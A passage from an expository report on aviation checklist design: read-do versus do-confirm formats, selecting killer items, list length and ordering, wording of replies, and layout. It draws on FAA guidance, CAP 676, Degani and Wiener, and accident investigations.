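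In that cockpit *c* was probably close to 1, because hardly anyone was checking. This may explain much of the disagreement between the FAA and Degani and Wiener. The FAA's warning about missed items fits do-confirm as hurried crews practice it. Degani and Wiener, in arguing for the method, assume that both pilots look before one of them replies.

Turner and Huntley reviewed accident summaries, pilots' incident reports and airline manuals, and drew on a survey of pilots. They did not test read-do against do-confirm, so their work does not settle which format is better.

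### Matching the format to the task

How often people do a task usually matters most in choosing a format, because it largely determines whether they know the task by heart. Airline crews can do their normal procedures reliably from memory. With do-confirm, the two pilots can share the work and do different parts at once. The FAA's order describes read-do as rigid, since both pilots have to attend to the same line.

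Crews have no familiar flow for most emergencies, so the order recommends read-do for most non-normal lists, partly because it makes the crew cross-check each other as they go. Inspectors can approve either format for normal lists, but "should not approve or accept" do-verify for an emergency procedure unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) quotes this as the FAA's current position.

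Airlines had mostly divided the formats this way already. Turner and Huntley reviewed manuals and checklists from 15 operators, and only one operator told its crews to use normal checklists as read-do.

When a familiar task changes, read-do is safer until people have learned the new version, even if they do the task daily. A pilot who has just changed aircraft may work from memory of the previous one, as investigators suspected the New Orleans crew did.

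The order of the steps also matters. Albright lists the 11 steps for starting a Gulfstream G450's auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power on the ground. The pilot performs a fire test, later turns on a fuel pump and the master switch, waits for a ready light and then presses the start button. A check afterwards could confirm that the pump is on, but it would catch a forgotten fire test only after the start. If doing a step late would be useless or harmful, the crew should use read-do. Do-confirm works just as well when the crew can set the switches in any order, as in much of the preparation for takeoff.

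Time pressure can favor either format. Read-do takes only one pass, but the crew must work at the reader's pace. Do-confirm adds a second pass, which the designer can schedule for a calmer moment than the work itself. In some emergencies, the crew have no time to use a checklist and must act from memory.

The designer should also ask whether the crew can reverse a wrong step. Do-confirm assumes that they can still correct a mistake after finding it. They can lower forgotten flaps at any point before takeoff, but if they discharge a fire extinguisher into the wrong engine, a later check can't undo it.

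The FAA order tells operators not to rely on a checklist to start changes in the aircraft's configuration, which limits the use of read-do even where the other criteria favor it. It advises crews to tie each change to an event, for instance by lowering the landing gear when they meet the radio beam that guides the final descent. Crews then have a cue to lower the gear even if they forget the checklist, and can use the checklist to catch the mistake if they forget the gear.

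### Mixing the formats

Few airlines use one format for everything. Degani and Wiener found that several combined the two formats, usually with do-confirm as the main method and read-do when starting the engines, after takeoff, and when securing the aircraft at the end of a flight. Read-do suits engine start because each step depends on the one before.

The choice is more debatable after takeoff. Some airlines used read-do then, but Albright, who wants it for nearly every other list, makes an exception because the pilots have to raise the gear and flaps at once and look out for other aircraft. Albright and the airlines may have been thinking of different parts of the climb, since the first few seconds are much busier than the next few minutes.

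Most of an emergency checklist is read-do, but its memory items are in effect do-confirm, because the crew do them from memory and then confirm them against the list. In CAP 676, the UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted these items at the very beginning of the procedure, so that the crew confirm them before reading and carrying out the rest. It also wanted few of them, since stress can impair recall.

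This exception is reasonable when a delay would be worse than a mistake, but the crew still needs to look at the switches again afterward. The assumption that people omit 1 step in 100 applies to practiced, routine work. A frightened crew doing something they have only rehearsed in a simulator will probably omit more, and they may not clearly remember the position of each switch.

### Confirming a step before taking it

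A second person has to confirm an irreversible action before anyone takes it, because neither format protects a crew from getting it wrong. A do-confirm check comes after the action, when it is too late, and a pilot using a read-do list can read the correct line and still pull the wrong lever.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 676 called for the monitoring pilot, the one not flying, to positively verify any critical item that could create a hazardous situation, such as an action that deactivates the flight controls. The Authority also wanted these items to look different from the rest of the list so that the crew would know when to slow down. Shutting down an engine is another such item. One pilot can put a hand on the lever and name it, then wait for the other to look and agree before moving it.

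Turner and Huntley summarize two incident reports that show what happens without this pause. In one, a twin-engine aircraft was climbing through 1,500 feet when a warning light came on for the right engine's electronic control. The experienced captain cut the fuel to both engines. According to the first officer, who was flying, the captain had not looked at the checklist or spoken to him first.

In the other case, a crew was working through the correct checklist for an electrical fault. The first officer started the auxiliary power unit as a backup and did not mention it. As it started, a low oil pressure light came on. The captain took it for an engine warning and shut down a healthy engine. Asking about the oil pressure would have exposed the mistake, because the first officer knew he had just started the auxiliary power unit.

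The FAA's order lists as an advantage of read-do that a second crew member can agree to an action before it is taken. But the format doesn't require that agreement. If one pilot reads "engine, shut down" and the other immediately shuts it down, they have followed the list without confirming anything. The designer has to make confirmation a separate step.

The second person also needs their own evidence. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his own instructions, then watch the assembler apply it with a wrench that had a built-in meter. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the torque. The assembler then pulled on the wrench while looking back at the inspector, who eventually said "OK, that's it". Swain and Guttmann estimated that the written procedure would catch nine errors in ten, but the way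 the two men carried it out was equivalent to one person working unchecked.

Confirmation works best when it is rarely required. In the NRC handbook, a checker misses half as many errors on an unusual, one-off request as on a routine check, because the unusual request gets more attention. Requiring two pilots to confirm an item also takes both of them away from their other tasks. One airline in Turner and Huntley's sample required replies from both pilots only for the flaps and landing gear, which Turner and Huntley thought was a good compromise. Both pilots should also confirm an irreversible action in an emergency, but they don't both need to confirm a cabin sign.

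### How long lists change the format

Degani and Wiener saw that crews with a long do-confirm list tend to start using it as a read-do list. The crews did this with simple switches, such as those for the lights, the transponder (which identifies the aircraft to controllers) and the airspeed probe heating, but Degani and Wiener feared that the habit would easily spread to safety-critical settings.

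The temptation is understandable. One airline's checklist for the DC-9-50, which flew short and medium routes, had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, and its pilots said they were worried about poor discipline. A crew flying several legs a day would have to set and then confirm hundreds of items.

A list that changes format in this way is usually worse than one designed as read-do. Its designer assumed the crew would already have done the work, so it may omit steps they do from memory, and its order may not suit someone doing the steps rather than confirming them. It probably also lacks a check-off. On the illustrative numbers, a crew using a long list without check-off misses 1 step in 100, so the list takes time but is barely more reliable than memory.

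Other crews kept the do-confirm order but hurried the confirmation. One pilot read several challenges in a row, and the other answered them all at once. Swain and Guttmann saw nuclear plant workers do much the same with check-off lists. They estimated that someone who looks at several items and then checks them all off misses a wrong setting 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 100 for someone who checks off each item while looking at it. They also assumed that only half of workers use check-off properly, and some reviewers of their handbook thought even that was too optimistic.

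Some pilots sensed that their checks were poor and added one of their own. They gave all the checklist replies first, then looked over the panels to verify them. Others ran a private checklist from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener point out that both habits depend on a spare moment without distractions, and crews least need the extra check at such moments.

The pilots who took these shortcuts were responding sensibly to a list that was too demanding, though more discipline might help. An airline that wants to use do-confirm has to make the list short enough that crews are still willing to check every item after finishing the work. If it can't, it should redesign the list as read-do, with all the steps in the order crews perform them and a way to mark each one.

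## Choosing the items: which steps are critical, how many to list and in what order

The designer of a do-confirm list must decide which steps are worth checking again, and airlines have decided this differently. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines' checklists for the Boeing 757, from engine start to just before takeoff. Leaving aside a few unique items, one airline listed 50 items and the other listed 13.

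### Complete lists and short lists

People who favor a complete list argue that if crews use it to verify that the aircraft is set up correctly, it should include every setup step, because crews won't double-check a step that isn't on it. The US federal rule could support them, since it called for "each item necessary" for safety, but it did not specify which items those are.

People who favor a short list point to how crews behave. A pilot on short routes may run the normal lists up to 30 times in one trip and, if they are long, is tempted to rush them, skip them, or check only the items that seem to matter. Pope (1991), in *Checklists*, describes business-jet operators who called for the complete list on the first flight of the day and a shortened one on later legs. Pilots who used the 81-item DC-9-50 list worried about poor discipline, and those in a hurry probably shortened it themselves,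 each in their own way.

Degani and Wiener lean toward the short list but concede that a crew may set something wrongly and the list will not reveal it. They doubt that the industry could ever agree on which items are important enough to include, and observe that legal departments would always include a doubtful one. They add that an airline can't easily measure a short list's success in daily flying and would find it even harder to defend one after an accident. Some managers seemed to require a very long list mainly to assure themselves that crews had done every step.

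Boeing took the opposite approach with the 757. Its 1985 flight manual limited the checklist to steps whose omission would have "a direct and adverse impact on normal operation" and left out anything the aircraft's alerting computer would announce to the crew. The Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, recommended almost the same rule a year later.

Some airlines flying the 757 listed items that the computer already covered, because computers can fail, as the takeoff warnings had at both Detroit and Dallas. Degani and Wiener use the gap between 50 and 13 items to show how much airlines disagreed about automation. A designer who copies a 13-item list for an aircraft with fewer alerts therefore has to add back the items that the missing alerts would have covered.

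Both sides of this dispute want the flaps on the checklist. They disagree about whether to include dozens of less critical items, and whether checking those items makes a crew less careful with the flaps.

### A test for killer items

Boeing's phrase "adverse impact on normal operation" is fairly loose, since a late departure might qualify. *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal version of Degani and Wiener's study, defines killer items more strictly, as those whose omission alone can lead to an accident. The designers of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist also considered how often people miss a step. *Perspectives in quality* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010) describes steps that are either deadly if missed, or high-risk and known to be repeatedly overlooked.

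Together these definitions suggest four questions to ask about any candidate:

1. Could missing this step cause severe harm on its own?
2. Do skilled people miss it?
3. Is there no other safeguard that would reliably catch the omission in time?
4. Can the crew check it, and put it right, at this pause point?

A step that gets four clear yeses belongs on the list. When skipping the step could kill someone, one well-documented omission should be enough for a yes to the second question, even without a pattern.

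| Question | Flaps, before takeoff | Shoulder harness | No-smoking sign, before landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm on its own? | Yes | Only if something else goes wrong | Unlikely for the aircraft, possible for cabin crew |
| Do skilled people miss it? | Yes, in several accidents | Disputed; some call it second nature | The sign was automatic |
| No other reliable safeguard? | Yes, because the alarm has failed | Probably not, since a pilot can feel the straps | No, it came on with the landing gear |
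| Checkable now? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | List it | Leave it off, unless reports show omissions | Leave it off |

Flaps show why the safeguard in the third question must be reliable. A designer who followed Boeing's rule strictly might leave them off the takeoff checklist, because an alarm should sound if the crew advance the throttles without setting them. But that alarm sounds at the last moment, on the runway, and it has failed in at least two fatal accidents. The case for listing flaps is weaker before landing, when pilots can feel their effect, so a designer has to repeat the test for each pause point.

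Degani and Wiener give the shoulder harness as an example of an item people disagree about. Some consider it critical, while others say that forgetting it is very unlikely to cause an accident and that pilots fasten it by habit. It fails the first question unless the designer counts injuries in a crash with another cause. If an airline's incident reports showed pilots repeatedly flying unstrapped, the airline would have reason to reconsider, because the harness would then be closer to the surgical designers' second category.

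At one airline, the no-smoking sign lit automatically when the landing gear came down, which told flight attendants to prepare the cabin. Twice, the airline's 757s landed with attendants standing in the aisle. Its FAA inspector then insisted that pilots operate the sign by hand, and added that step to the Before Landing list. The change gave pilots another task at one of the busiest points of the flight, which the automatic sign was meant to spare them. Degani and Wiener do not explain why the attendants were still standing. If the sign came on too late, an earlier call to the cabin would have been a more direct remedy.

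The fourth question can move an item to a different list. Fuel is critical, but a crew can't confirm it until the fuel truck has come, as at Denver. Ground staff close the cargo doors just before engine start, so a pilot who finds them on the preflight list can only postpone the item.

One item can sometimes stand for several steps. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a report to the FAA (Mauro, Barshi and colleagues, 2016), recommends listing only critical items and "representative items". For example, if all the engine gauges read normal after a start, the crew must have carried out the whole starting sequence correctly, so they can check the gauges instead of each step. This saves many lines, but it works only if the reading would look wrong whenever someone had left out a step. The designer should check this for each step.

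### How the surgical checklist's items were chosen

The designers of the surgical checklist started with far more material than they could use. According to Weiser and colleagues, they compiled a document of practices known to benefit surgical patients, which experts from low-, middle- and high-income countries reviewed, proposing further topics. The designers kept only the topics that mattered in every operating room, rich or poor, and turned them into possible items.

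Each item had to be something the team could confirm aloud and correct on the spot. For example, someone asks whether the patient has had antibiotics before the incision, and if not, the team can give them. The item doesn't include instructions for the anesthetist on how to do it. Weiser and colleagues warn that people making a checklist tend to specify every step of care, and they credit aviation with the lesson of listing only the "killer items".

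The checklist's designers had weaker evidence than aviation had about which steps people miss, because hospitals seldom recognized or publicized their errors and medical simulators were much less advanced than flight simulators. The designers therefore relied on surgeons, anesthetists, nurses, biomedical engineers and safety specialists to agree on where errors probably occur. This was a sensible way to begin, but a panel of experts can overlook mistakes that its members make without noticing.

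They also wanted a checklist that a team could finish in 60 to 90 seconds in most situations, so they had to weigh each extra item against the time it took. According to Boston University, the final 19 items take about two minutes, slightly longer than they had planned.

Some of those items would fail the test for killer items. A patient is unlikely to die simply because the surgeon and the nurse did not exchange names. But the designers also wanted the list to get the team talking. Pilots brief each other before a flight as a separate routine. Many surgical teams had no such habit, so the designers built a briefing into the checklist. They also included open questions that nobody can answer by looking at a dial, such as which critical events the team might expect. A designer can reasonably include items like these, as long as their purpose is clear and they don't crowd out the killer items.

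Hospitals may adapt the list to their own work, but its designers discourage them from removing a safety step unless another process already makes sure it happens. The third question of the test therefore applies to removing an item as well as to adding one.

### How many items

*The Checklist Manifesto* repeats a rule of thumb that a checklist should have five to nine items, and links it to the limits of working memory. The range comes from the psychologist George Miller, who estimated in 1956 that people can normally hold seven things in mind, plus or minus two.

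That is a poor reason for limiting a written list. A pilot reading from a card needs to keep only the current line in mind, because the others stay on the card. Interruptions and postponed items do strain the crew's memory, but then the crew has to remember only their place or the postponed item, which is one or two things, not nine. Miller also found that people can group items into chunks and remember the chunks, however large each one is. Degani and Wiener use his work to argue for grouping the lines of a long list, and do not derive a maximum length from it.

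Time is a better reason to keep a checklist short. In Albright's trials with the Gulfstream G150, crews using read-do took about six seconds an item, and the surgical checklist has a similar pace. Nine items would take just under a minute, and 76 would take more than seven. Over seven minutes, the crew are more likely to get a radio call or stop looking properly at what they are checking. At that pace, the surgical designers' 60 to 90 seconds allows 10 to 15 items, so the limit need not be nine.

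Another common argument for short lists uses simple probability. If a crew skip each item with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of skipping at least one of *n* items is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises with *n*. Swain and Guttmann's estimates of *p*, from nuclear plants, were 3 in 1,000 for a long list with check-off and 1 in 100 for a long list without it.

| Number of items | Example | Chance of skipping at least one, at 3 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 |
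|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Top of the five-to-nine range | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| 13 | Boeing 757, shorter version | 3.8% | 12% |
| 50 | Boeing 757, longer version | 14% | 39% |
| 76 | Longest Before Engine Start list that Degani and Wiener describe | 20% | 53% |

The figures show that users of the 76-item list will quite often miss something on it, but they don't show that those users are in more danger. The nine-item crew skip fewer listed items largely because the other 67 steps are not on their list, and nobody checks those. The chance of skipping the flaps line is 3 in 1,000 with either list. The formula also ignores the fact that omissions tend to come in clusters, because one interruption can make a crew jump several lines.

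A longer checklist is more dangerous only if it makes people worse at checking each item. Swain and Guttmann thought it did, and their lower error rate for short lists, 1 in 1,000, would cut the nine-item figure in the table from 2.7 to 0.9 percent. But their rates were expert estimates, and they wrote only that a growing list "may" raise the chance of overlooking any given item.

Suppose a crew carries out 76 steps from memory, nine of which are killer items, and omits 1 step in 100. They then confirm the work in one of three ways.

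| List and quality of check | Killer items left undone per 1,000 flights | Lesser steps left undone per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 items, check misses 1 omission in 10 | 9 | 670 |
| 76 items, check misses 1 omission in 10 | 9 | 67 |
| 76 items, hurried check misses half | 45 | 335 |

If crews check a long list as carefully as a short one, the complete list is better. If its length makes them hurry, as in the bottom row, they make half as many lesser omissions as with the short list but five times as many dangerous ones. The two miss rates come from the range Swain and Guttmann gave for one person checking another, but nobody has shown that a long list raises a crew's miss rate from the lower figure to the higher. Degani and Wiener saw crews take shortcuts with long lists and heard many pilots complain of skipping items in them, but did not measure how often a crew missed a killer item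 as a result.

The case for short lists therefore rests mainly on observed behavior and judgement about it, and less on the arithmetic. The case is still good for short-haul flying, where crews run the lists many times a day. Long-haul pilots run them once or twice a day and told Degani and Wiener that they minded a detailed list less. They also have fewer places to land if they discover a mistake over an ocean. For these reasons, Mauro and colleagues let an airline set different lengths for the two kinds of flying. Their general advice to include whatever is needed and otherwise keep the list short is sensible, but not much help without a test for whether each item is needed.

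### Putting the items in order

The aircraft's systems determine some of the order. A crew can't check hydraulic pressure before switching on the pumps, and on many aircraft they can't lower the flaps until a running engine supplies hydraulic pressure. Other items, such as altimeters and lights, could go almost anywhere in the list.

The obvious order for cockpit setup items is the layout of the cockpit. Crews set up the aircraft by moving across the panels in a practiced sequence, and a checklist that follows the same path is easier to learn. It may also make an item harder to skip, because each switch draws attention to the next. Degani and Wiener suggest working from the top of a panel to the bottom, because people expect that order and it is less tiring for the arms and head.

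They also want the most critical items at the top of the list. Captains usually call for a checklist when things are quiet, so the crew will probably finish the first item without interruption, but the chance that they have been interrupted grows with each item. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 2 percent during each item. The crew would get through the first item without interruption 98 times in 100, the first nine items 83 times, and the first 76 only about 22 times.

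The two principles conflict when a killer item lies at the end of the sweep. Degani and Wiener would then usually put the killer item first. Moving the flaps to the top makes the pilots look at one lever out of sequence, but that is a small nuisance compared with the risk of leaving them near the bottom, where the crew may never reach them or may reach them in a rush, as the Delta crew did at Dallas.

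Degani and Wiener give critical items the same priority over another guideline, that the list should keep pace with fuelers, gate agents and other people outside the cockpit. This is harder to accept, because if the crew can't yet complete an item, putting it first means they will have to postpone it. Moving it to a later list would be safer.

Turner and Huntley recommend nearly the opposite order, with safety-critical items such as the landing gear and flaps listed last before takeoff and landing. This is presumably so that the crew check each setting shortly before they depend on it, which leaves less time for anyone to change it. Neither pair tested their order against the other.

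The disagreement matters most on long lists, since on a Before Takeoff list of three or four items the crew reach the last item within half a minute of the first. A designer can largely satisfy both recommendations by putting the flaps at the top of the long list that crews run early, and again on a very short list before takeoff. Mauro and colleagues think order matters less when a list is short and the sweep before it is well designed, and would then let the items follow the sweep.

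### Repeating an item and grouping the rest

Repeating even the one or two killer items that may change lengthens the lists, and Degani and Wiener admit in *Cockpit Checklists* that they ask for both brevity and repetition. In the earlier study, they noted the irony that repetition was most common at airlines whose lists were already long. Crews who check an item several times before every takeoff may start to treat each check as unimportant.

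Mauro and colleagues, who include Degani, are more doubtful. They argue that asking again is unlikely to change the minds of people who believe they have already done something, and would rather have the crew check the same thing in a different way. For example, the crew confirm the flaps on the Before Taxi list, then briefly push the throttles forward and back during the Before Takeoff list. If they have forgotten the flaps, the takeoff alarm should sound.

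This check is clever because it doesn't depend on what the pilots expect to see. But Mauro and colleagues note that the alarm has failed before, that a gentle push may not trigger it, and that it can't detect flaps extended to the wrong setting. The last limit is important because a late change of runway was one of Degani and Wiener's main reasons for a second check. To catch a wrong setting, the crew have to compare the flap lever with the latest takeoff figures. Before choosing the second check, a designer should decide whether the crew are more likely to leave the flaps unextended or to set them wrongly.

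Grouping helps when a list has to stay long. Degani and Wiener advise grouping the items by system, such as hydraulic or electrical, and leaving a visible gap between groups. A pilot who loses their place can then at least remember which system the crew had reached.

The designer can also split the list. Degani and Wiener describe crews who faced up to 76 items before starting the engines on the first flight of the day, and 37 at later stops. They call a single list of 76 "somewhat absurd". The work from arriving at the aircraft to taking off might be divided into two lists or five. But each extra list needs its own cue and is another list the crew can forget, so five short lists are not necessarily safer than two longer ones.

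Where the designer splits the list matters at least as much. Pilots can take as long as they need after pushback, once the ground crew have left, the engines are running and the parking brake is set, but at the edge of the runway they are under pressure to take off. Mauro and colleagues therefore prefer a long Before Taxi list and a very short Before Takeoff list.

### How lists grow

According to Turner and Huntley, checklists grew longer partly because aircraft became larger and more complex, giving pilots more to remember. New cockpit equipment also adds items. An airline may add items that hardly matter on one type of aircraft so that all its fleets use similar lists.

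Checklists also grow after incidents. Degani and Wiener describe managers who learn that one pilot made a mistake and add a line to the checklist because others could make it too. Adding a line takes little effort, and it shows an inspector that someone has dealt with the problem. Degani and Wiener call the result a "dumping site". The no-smoking sign got onto its list this way. Pilots who find lines like that on a checklist may take the rest of it less seriously, including the lines about flaps and fuel.

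When a crew misses a step, Mauro and colleagues advise airlines to find out why before adding a checklist item, because a new item often won't fix the cause. If the crew forgot an item because the checklist came at a bad moment, they need a better pause point, and another item would only make the checklist take longer.

Frequent changes are a problem even when they don't make the list longer. The manufacturer's checklist for the commuter aircraft that crashed at New Orleans changed seven times between January and May 1987. The NTSB suspected that the original design had been inadequate and that the revisions may have confused crews.

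Removing an item is harder than adding one, because whoever removes it may be blamed for the next accident. According to Weiser and colleagues, airlines rarely delete anything from a manufacturer's list, and the FAA typically has them send a revised list back to the manufacturer to check that nothing essential was dropped. Applying the four questions to every existing item whenever someone proposes a new one can help keep the list from growing. At least one airline, which flew mainly short routes, shortened the lists for its whole Boeing 737 fleet by applying the 757's critical-items-only approach.

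### When a list is too easy to memorize

A very short list can fail because crews learn it by heart and stop reading it. The two 757 crews who ran none of their in-flight checklists for a whole leg had a minimal list. Degani and Wiener thought crews were tempted to memorize it because it was so short.

That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Both crews had the captain as reader, but both were also flying a short leg after a long one, the last of the day. Crews also memorized lists on older aircraft. Degani and Wiener watched a Boeing 727 flight engineer run the checklists from memory for an entire trip, with the card stuck in a crack at the edge of the panel. Other pilots took out the card at night but never turned on a light to read it. With enough repetition, people can probably memorize a list of almost any practical length.

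Adding less important items to a short list would waste the crew's time without making them read the list. Favoring items whose correct answer changes from flight to flight would help more. A pilot can recite "fuel pumps, on" without looking at anything, but has to read a gauge to say how much fuel is aboard.

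## Wording and laying out the items

The most important rule of wording is that the reply to a checklist item should give the value or position the pilot can see, such as "altimeters 30.10" (the air-pressure setting), and never just "checked" or "set". Many of the airline checklists that Degani and Wiener examined broke this rule.

They quote a pilot whose crew were taxiing out late at night, tired and rushed. The first officer normally entered a takeoff speed in the autopilot, but this time left the landing speed in place. A marker on the airspeed dial, which pilots call a bug, was also still set to a landing speed. When the pilot reading the checklist reached the thrust and airspeed items, both pilots looked and thought the bugs were in their usual arrangement, and one replied "checked and set". They noticed the mistake during the takeoff roll.

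These pilots looked at the dial, but nothing required them to read the number on it. If the reply had been a number, one pilot would have had to find it on the dial, and the other would have heard a landing speed just before takeoff. The pilot who reported the incident pointed out that saying the number takes no longer. According to Degani and Wiener, saying the takeoff speeds aloud can also help the crew prepare mentally for takeoff.

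A vague reply gives the listener nothing to check. During their field study, Degani and Wiener heard a pilot answer the fuel item with "we are OK" and saw others hold up a thumb. Some pilots depart from the standard words to show their own style or competence. Others do so because they find the words cumbersome, and a designer can help them by keeping the replies short.

Degani and Wiener ask for an item's actual status in their discussion but its desired status in their appendix guideline. The difference matters when the designer prints the reply on the card. If the correct setting is always the same, as with a pump that must be on, the card should show it so that the crew know what is correct. If the setting varies, the designer should leave a blank for the crew to fill from the instrument. A printed value would be wrong on some flights, and on the others the pilot could read it off the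 card without checking the instrument.

### The right words with the wrong setting

A well-worded reply does not guarantee that a crew member has checked the item. On Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, the first officer gave the full flap reply, covering the lever position, the dial reading and the green slat light, in under a second while the flaps were retracted. The plane crashed, killing 14 of the 108 people aboard. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that investigators found the flap lever in the retracted position, so a careful look at the lever alone would probably have exposed the mistake.

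In *Avoiding Traps*, Barshi (2021), a psychologist at NASA, explains such replies as a side effect of expertise. An experienced pilot can correct a slight roll without noticing it, and can answer a familiar challenge in the same way. Barshi reports that eye-tracking studies at NASA found that pilots sometimes don't look where they should, and sometimes look but see what they expect to see. The studies confirm that the problem exists, but Barshi gives no figures for how common it is.

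A checklist item can require a pilot to answer with a number, but its wording can't ensure that the pilot reads the number from the instrument. The pilot is most likely to do so when there is no other way to know the answer. A crew that uses the same flap setting on most takeoffs can learn "fifteen, fifteen, green light" by heart. Even with an altimeter setting such as "30.10", a pilot who has just heard the pressure over the radio can repeat it without looking at the altimeter.

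In another report that Degani and Wiener quote, a second officer gave the usual reply that a hydraulic valve was closed, although its switch was open, and the captain then told the ground crew it was closed. Hydraulic pressure reached the nosewheel steering, and the tow bar broke during pushback. The pilot who wrote the report could attribute the mistake only to expectation.

A pilot can also read the instrument correctly and still miss the error. On a 95-degree day, a crew whose plane was near its maximum weight worked out that they needed flaps 5 for takeoff, not their usual flaps 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, but then set the flaps and speed bugs for flaps 1 and confirmed "flaps 1" on the checklist. One of them realized the mistake halfway down the takeoff roll and moved the flap lever.

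The reply matched the setting, but the item didn't make the crew compare that setting with the one they needed that day. A designer could ask for both numbers, for example "flaps, five required, five set". The pilot would take the first from the takeoff calculation and the second from the indicator. This makes the reply a little longer, so it is best kept for settings that vary and could cause an accident if wrong.

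### Looking and touching before speaking

A checklist's wording can't ensure that pilots check an item before they reply, so some advice covers how they should check. The NTSB safety alert *Preventing Rote Callouts* (2012) advises pilots to look at an indicator every time, for long enough to be sure of its reading. It describes three accidents in which pilots called out what they expected to see.

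In one accident, a Boeing 757 landed at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2010. The captain called "deployed" although the speedbrakes, wing panels that help an aircraft stop, had not come up, and called "two in reverse" although neither thrust reverser had fully deployed. Both systems had mechanical defects. The captain believed the speedbrakes were up and so did not deploy them by hand, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In another accident, at Madrid in 2008, the first officer called out the correct flap setting, but the crew took off with the flaps retracted, as the Delta crew had done 20 years earlier.

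Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots also touch each control or display as they check it. Touching guides the eyes to the right place and keeps them from moving on to the next switch. It should also slow the reply, since a pilot can hardly reach for a lever, look at it and answer in under a second. In laboratory experiments that Degani and Wiener cite, people made more errors when they responded faster.

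But touching a lever confirms only the setting the crew have selected. The pilot has to look at the indicator to find out whether the mechanism has failed, as it did at Jackson Hole. The NTSB also suggests looking for a second sign, such as the change in speed and pitch when the flaps extend in flight.

Touching can also become a habit. Degani and Wiener watched pilots touch the checklist card in its slot, leave it there, and recite the items from memory.

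### Rewriting a bad list

A short example shows how the other rules work. Suppose an imaginary aircraft has one fuel pump for each engine and a crossfeed valve that lets either pump supply both. A hurried designer might write this read-do list for a failed left pump:

**FUEL**

- L PUMP CHECK AND OFF
- R PUMP CHECK AND ON
- BALANCE VALVE OPEN AND MONITOR PRESSURE
- IF PRESSURE STILL LOW LAND ASAP OTHERWISE CONTINUE
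- NOTE: DO NOT OPEN BALANCE VALVE IF LEAK SUSPECTED

A better version would be:

**LEFT FUEL PUMP FAILURE**

Condition: the left LOW PRESSURE light is on.

| Step | Item | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **LEFT** PUMP switch | Off |
| 2 | **RIGHT** PUMP switch | On |
| | **Caution:** if fuel may be leaking, leave CROSSFEED closed and go to the Fuel Leak list. | |
| 3 | CROSSFEED switch | Open |
| 4 | Left fuel pressure gauge | ___ psi |
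| 5 | Choose one: | |
| | Pressure 20 psi or more | Continue the flight. **End of list.** |
| | Pressure below 20 psi | Land at the nearest suitable airport. **End of list.** |

The old title could mean either a leak or a low tank. The new one names the fault, and the line beneath it helps the crew confirm they have the right list. The UK Civil Aviation Authority also suggested printing a picture of the warning light.

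The description shouldn't be too narrow, though. In one incident described in CAP 676, a crew with a surging engine found the stall procedure but took no action, because the text said a particular warning would appear on the cockpit display. Their handbook lacked explanatory notes from the full manual that would have led them to complete the procedure.

The new list also uses the names on the controls. The panel has no "balance valve", only a switch labeled CROSSFEED, and a pilot under stress shouldn't have to work out that the two are the same. Degani and Wiener found that manufacturers used several names for the control that starts an engine, including "master lever", "start lever" and "engine switch". Pilots who change aircraft can easily keep using the old name.

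Each line now covers one action. With "check and off", a pilot can do half the work and still feel able to answer. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, imagine a pilot who hears the challenge "pressurization?", glances at one selector on a panel with six switches and two selectors, and replies "set". Both pilots in the story later pass out from lack of oxygen. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, much the same thing happened on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that crashed in Greece in 2005. In a short normal checklist, the designer can often name the one switch that matters instead of giving every switch its own line.

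In the old version, the crew would open the valve before reading the warning about leaks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes a crew who had trouble turning and pulled a handle to disconnect the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, but didn't pull hard enough. The checklist mentioned the force needed only in a note at the bottom, which the pilot didn't read, and the crew had to divert to Manchester.

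The old fourth line crams a condition and two possible actions into one sentence. The new list separates the two outcomes, so the crew can find the one that applies and ignore the other. Each outcome has its own end marker, which also cues the completion call.

The new list spells out the side in bold because "L PUMP" and "R PUMP" differ by a single letter. CAP 676 describes a fatal accident in which a crew had landing gear trouble during an approach. Their checklist, printed in capitals, included steps to open the "L/G ALTERNATE RELEASE DOOR", pull a release handle, and then open the "L/G ALTERNATE EXTENSION DOOR". The captain told the first officer to skip some of the checks, and the first officer missed the handle step between the two similar lines. The captain tried to help, and the aircraft hit the ground, killing four people.

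The similar lines were only part of the cause. The aircraft was already below its proper approach path, nobody called out the heights, and the crew had never completed training in the full procedure. Still, the UK Civil Aviation Authority judged that the wording had contributed to the missed step, and printed an improved version with numbers, lower-case letters and bold type. Numbers help pilots keep their place and tell each other where to resume.

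The rewritten list takes up more of the page but adds no work for the crew. CAP 676 called for no more words than necessary, but also warned that a list with too few can take longer to read and understand. A designer who needs a shorter list should remove unnecessary steps before cutting words that make the remaining steps clear.

### Memory items

Memory items need particularly careful wording, because the crew act on them before they open the list. The assessment table in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 676 gives a preferred limit of "four or less" per procedure, while a later chapter gives fewer than four and sets a maximum of six for aircraft with more than one pilot. A pilot flying alone might need more memory items, because nobody else can share the work.

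Because stress impairs recall, CAP 676 limits memory items to the actions needed to stabilize the situation. It cites Degani and Wiener's study in support, but that study covers normal checklists and did not test how many emergency steps a pilot can recall. The limit of four memory items is therefore a judgement, though a sensible one, and a designer should include a fifth if it is needed to keep the aircraft under control.

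The Authority wanted a box, shading or separate numbering to set these items apart at the top of the list. Each line should include any detail that determines whether the action works. The crew who diverted to Manchester remembered to pull the aileron handle, a memory item, but might have pulled harder if the line had read "pull hard until it releases".

### Type and layout

CAP 676 also gave detailed advice on printing emergency lists.

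| Feature | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Lower case with initial capitals, in a sans serif type such as Arial | Blocks of capitals are harder to read, and crews need to tell letters apart easily |
| Size | Legible at 600 mm; usually 12-point, and larger for smoke procedures | 600 mm is about arm's length, and small type may be illegible in poor light |
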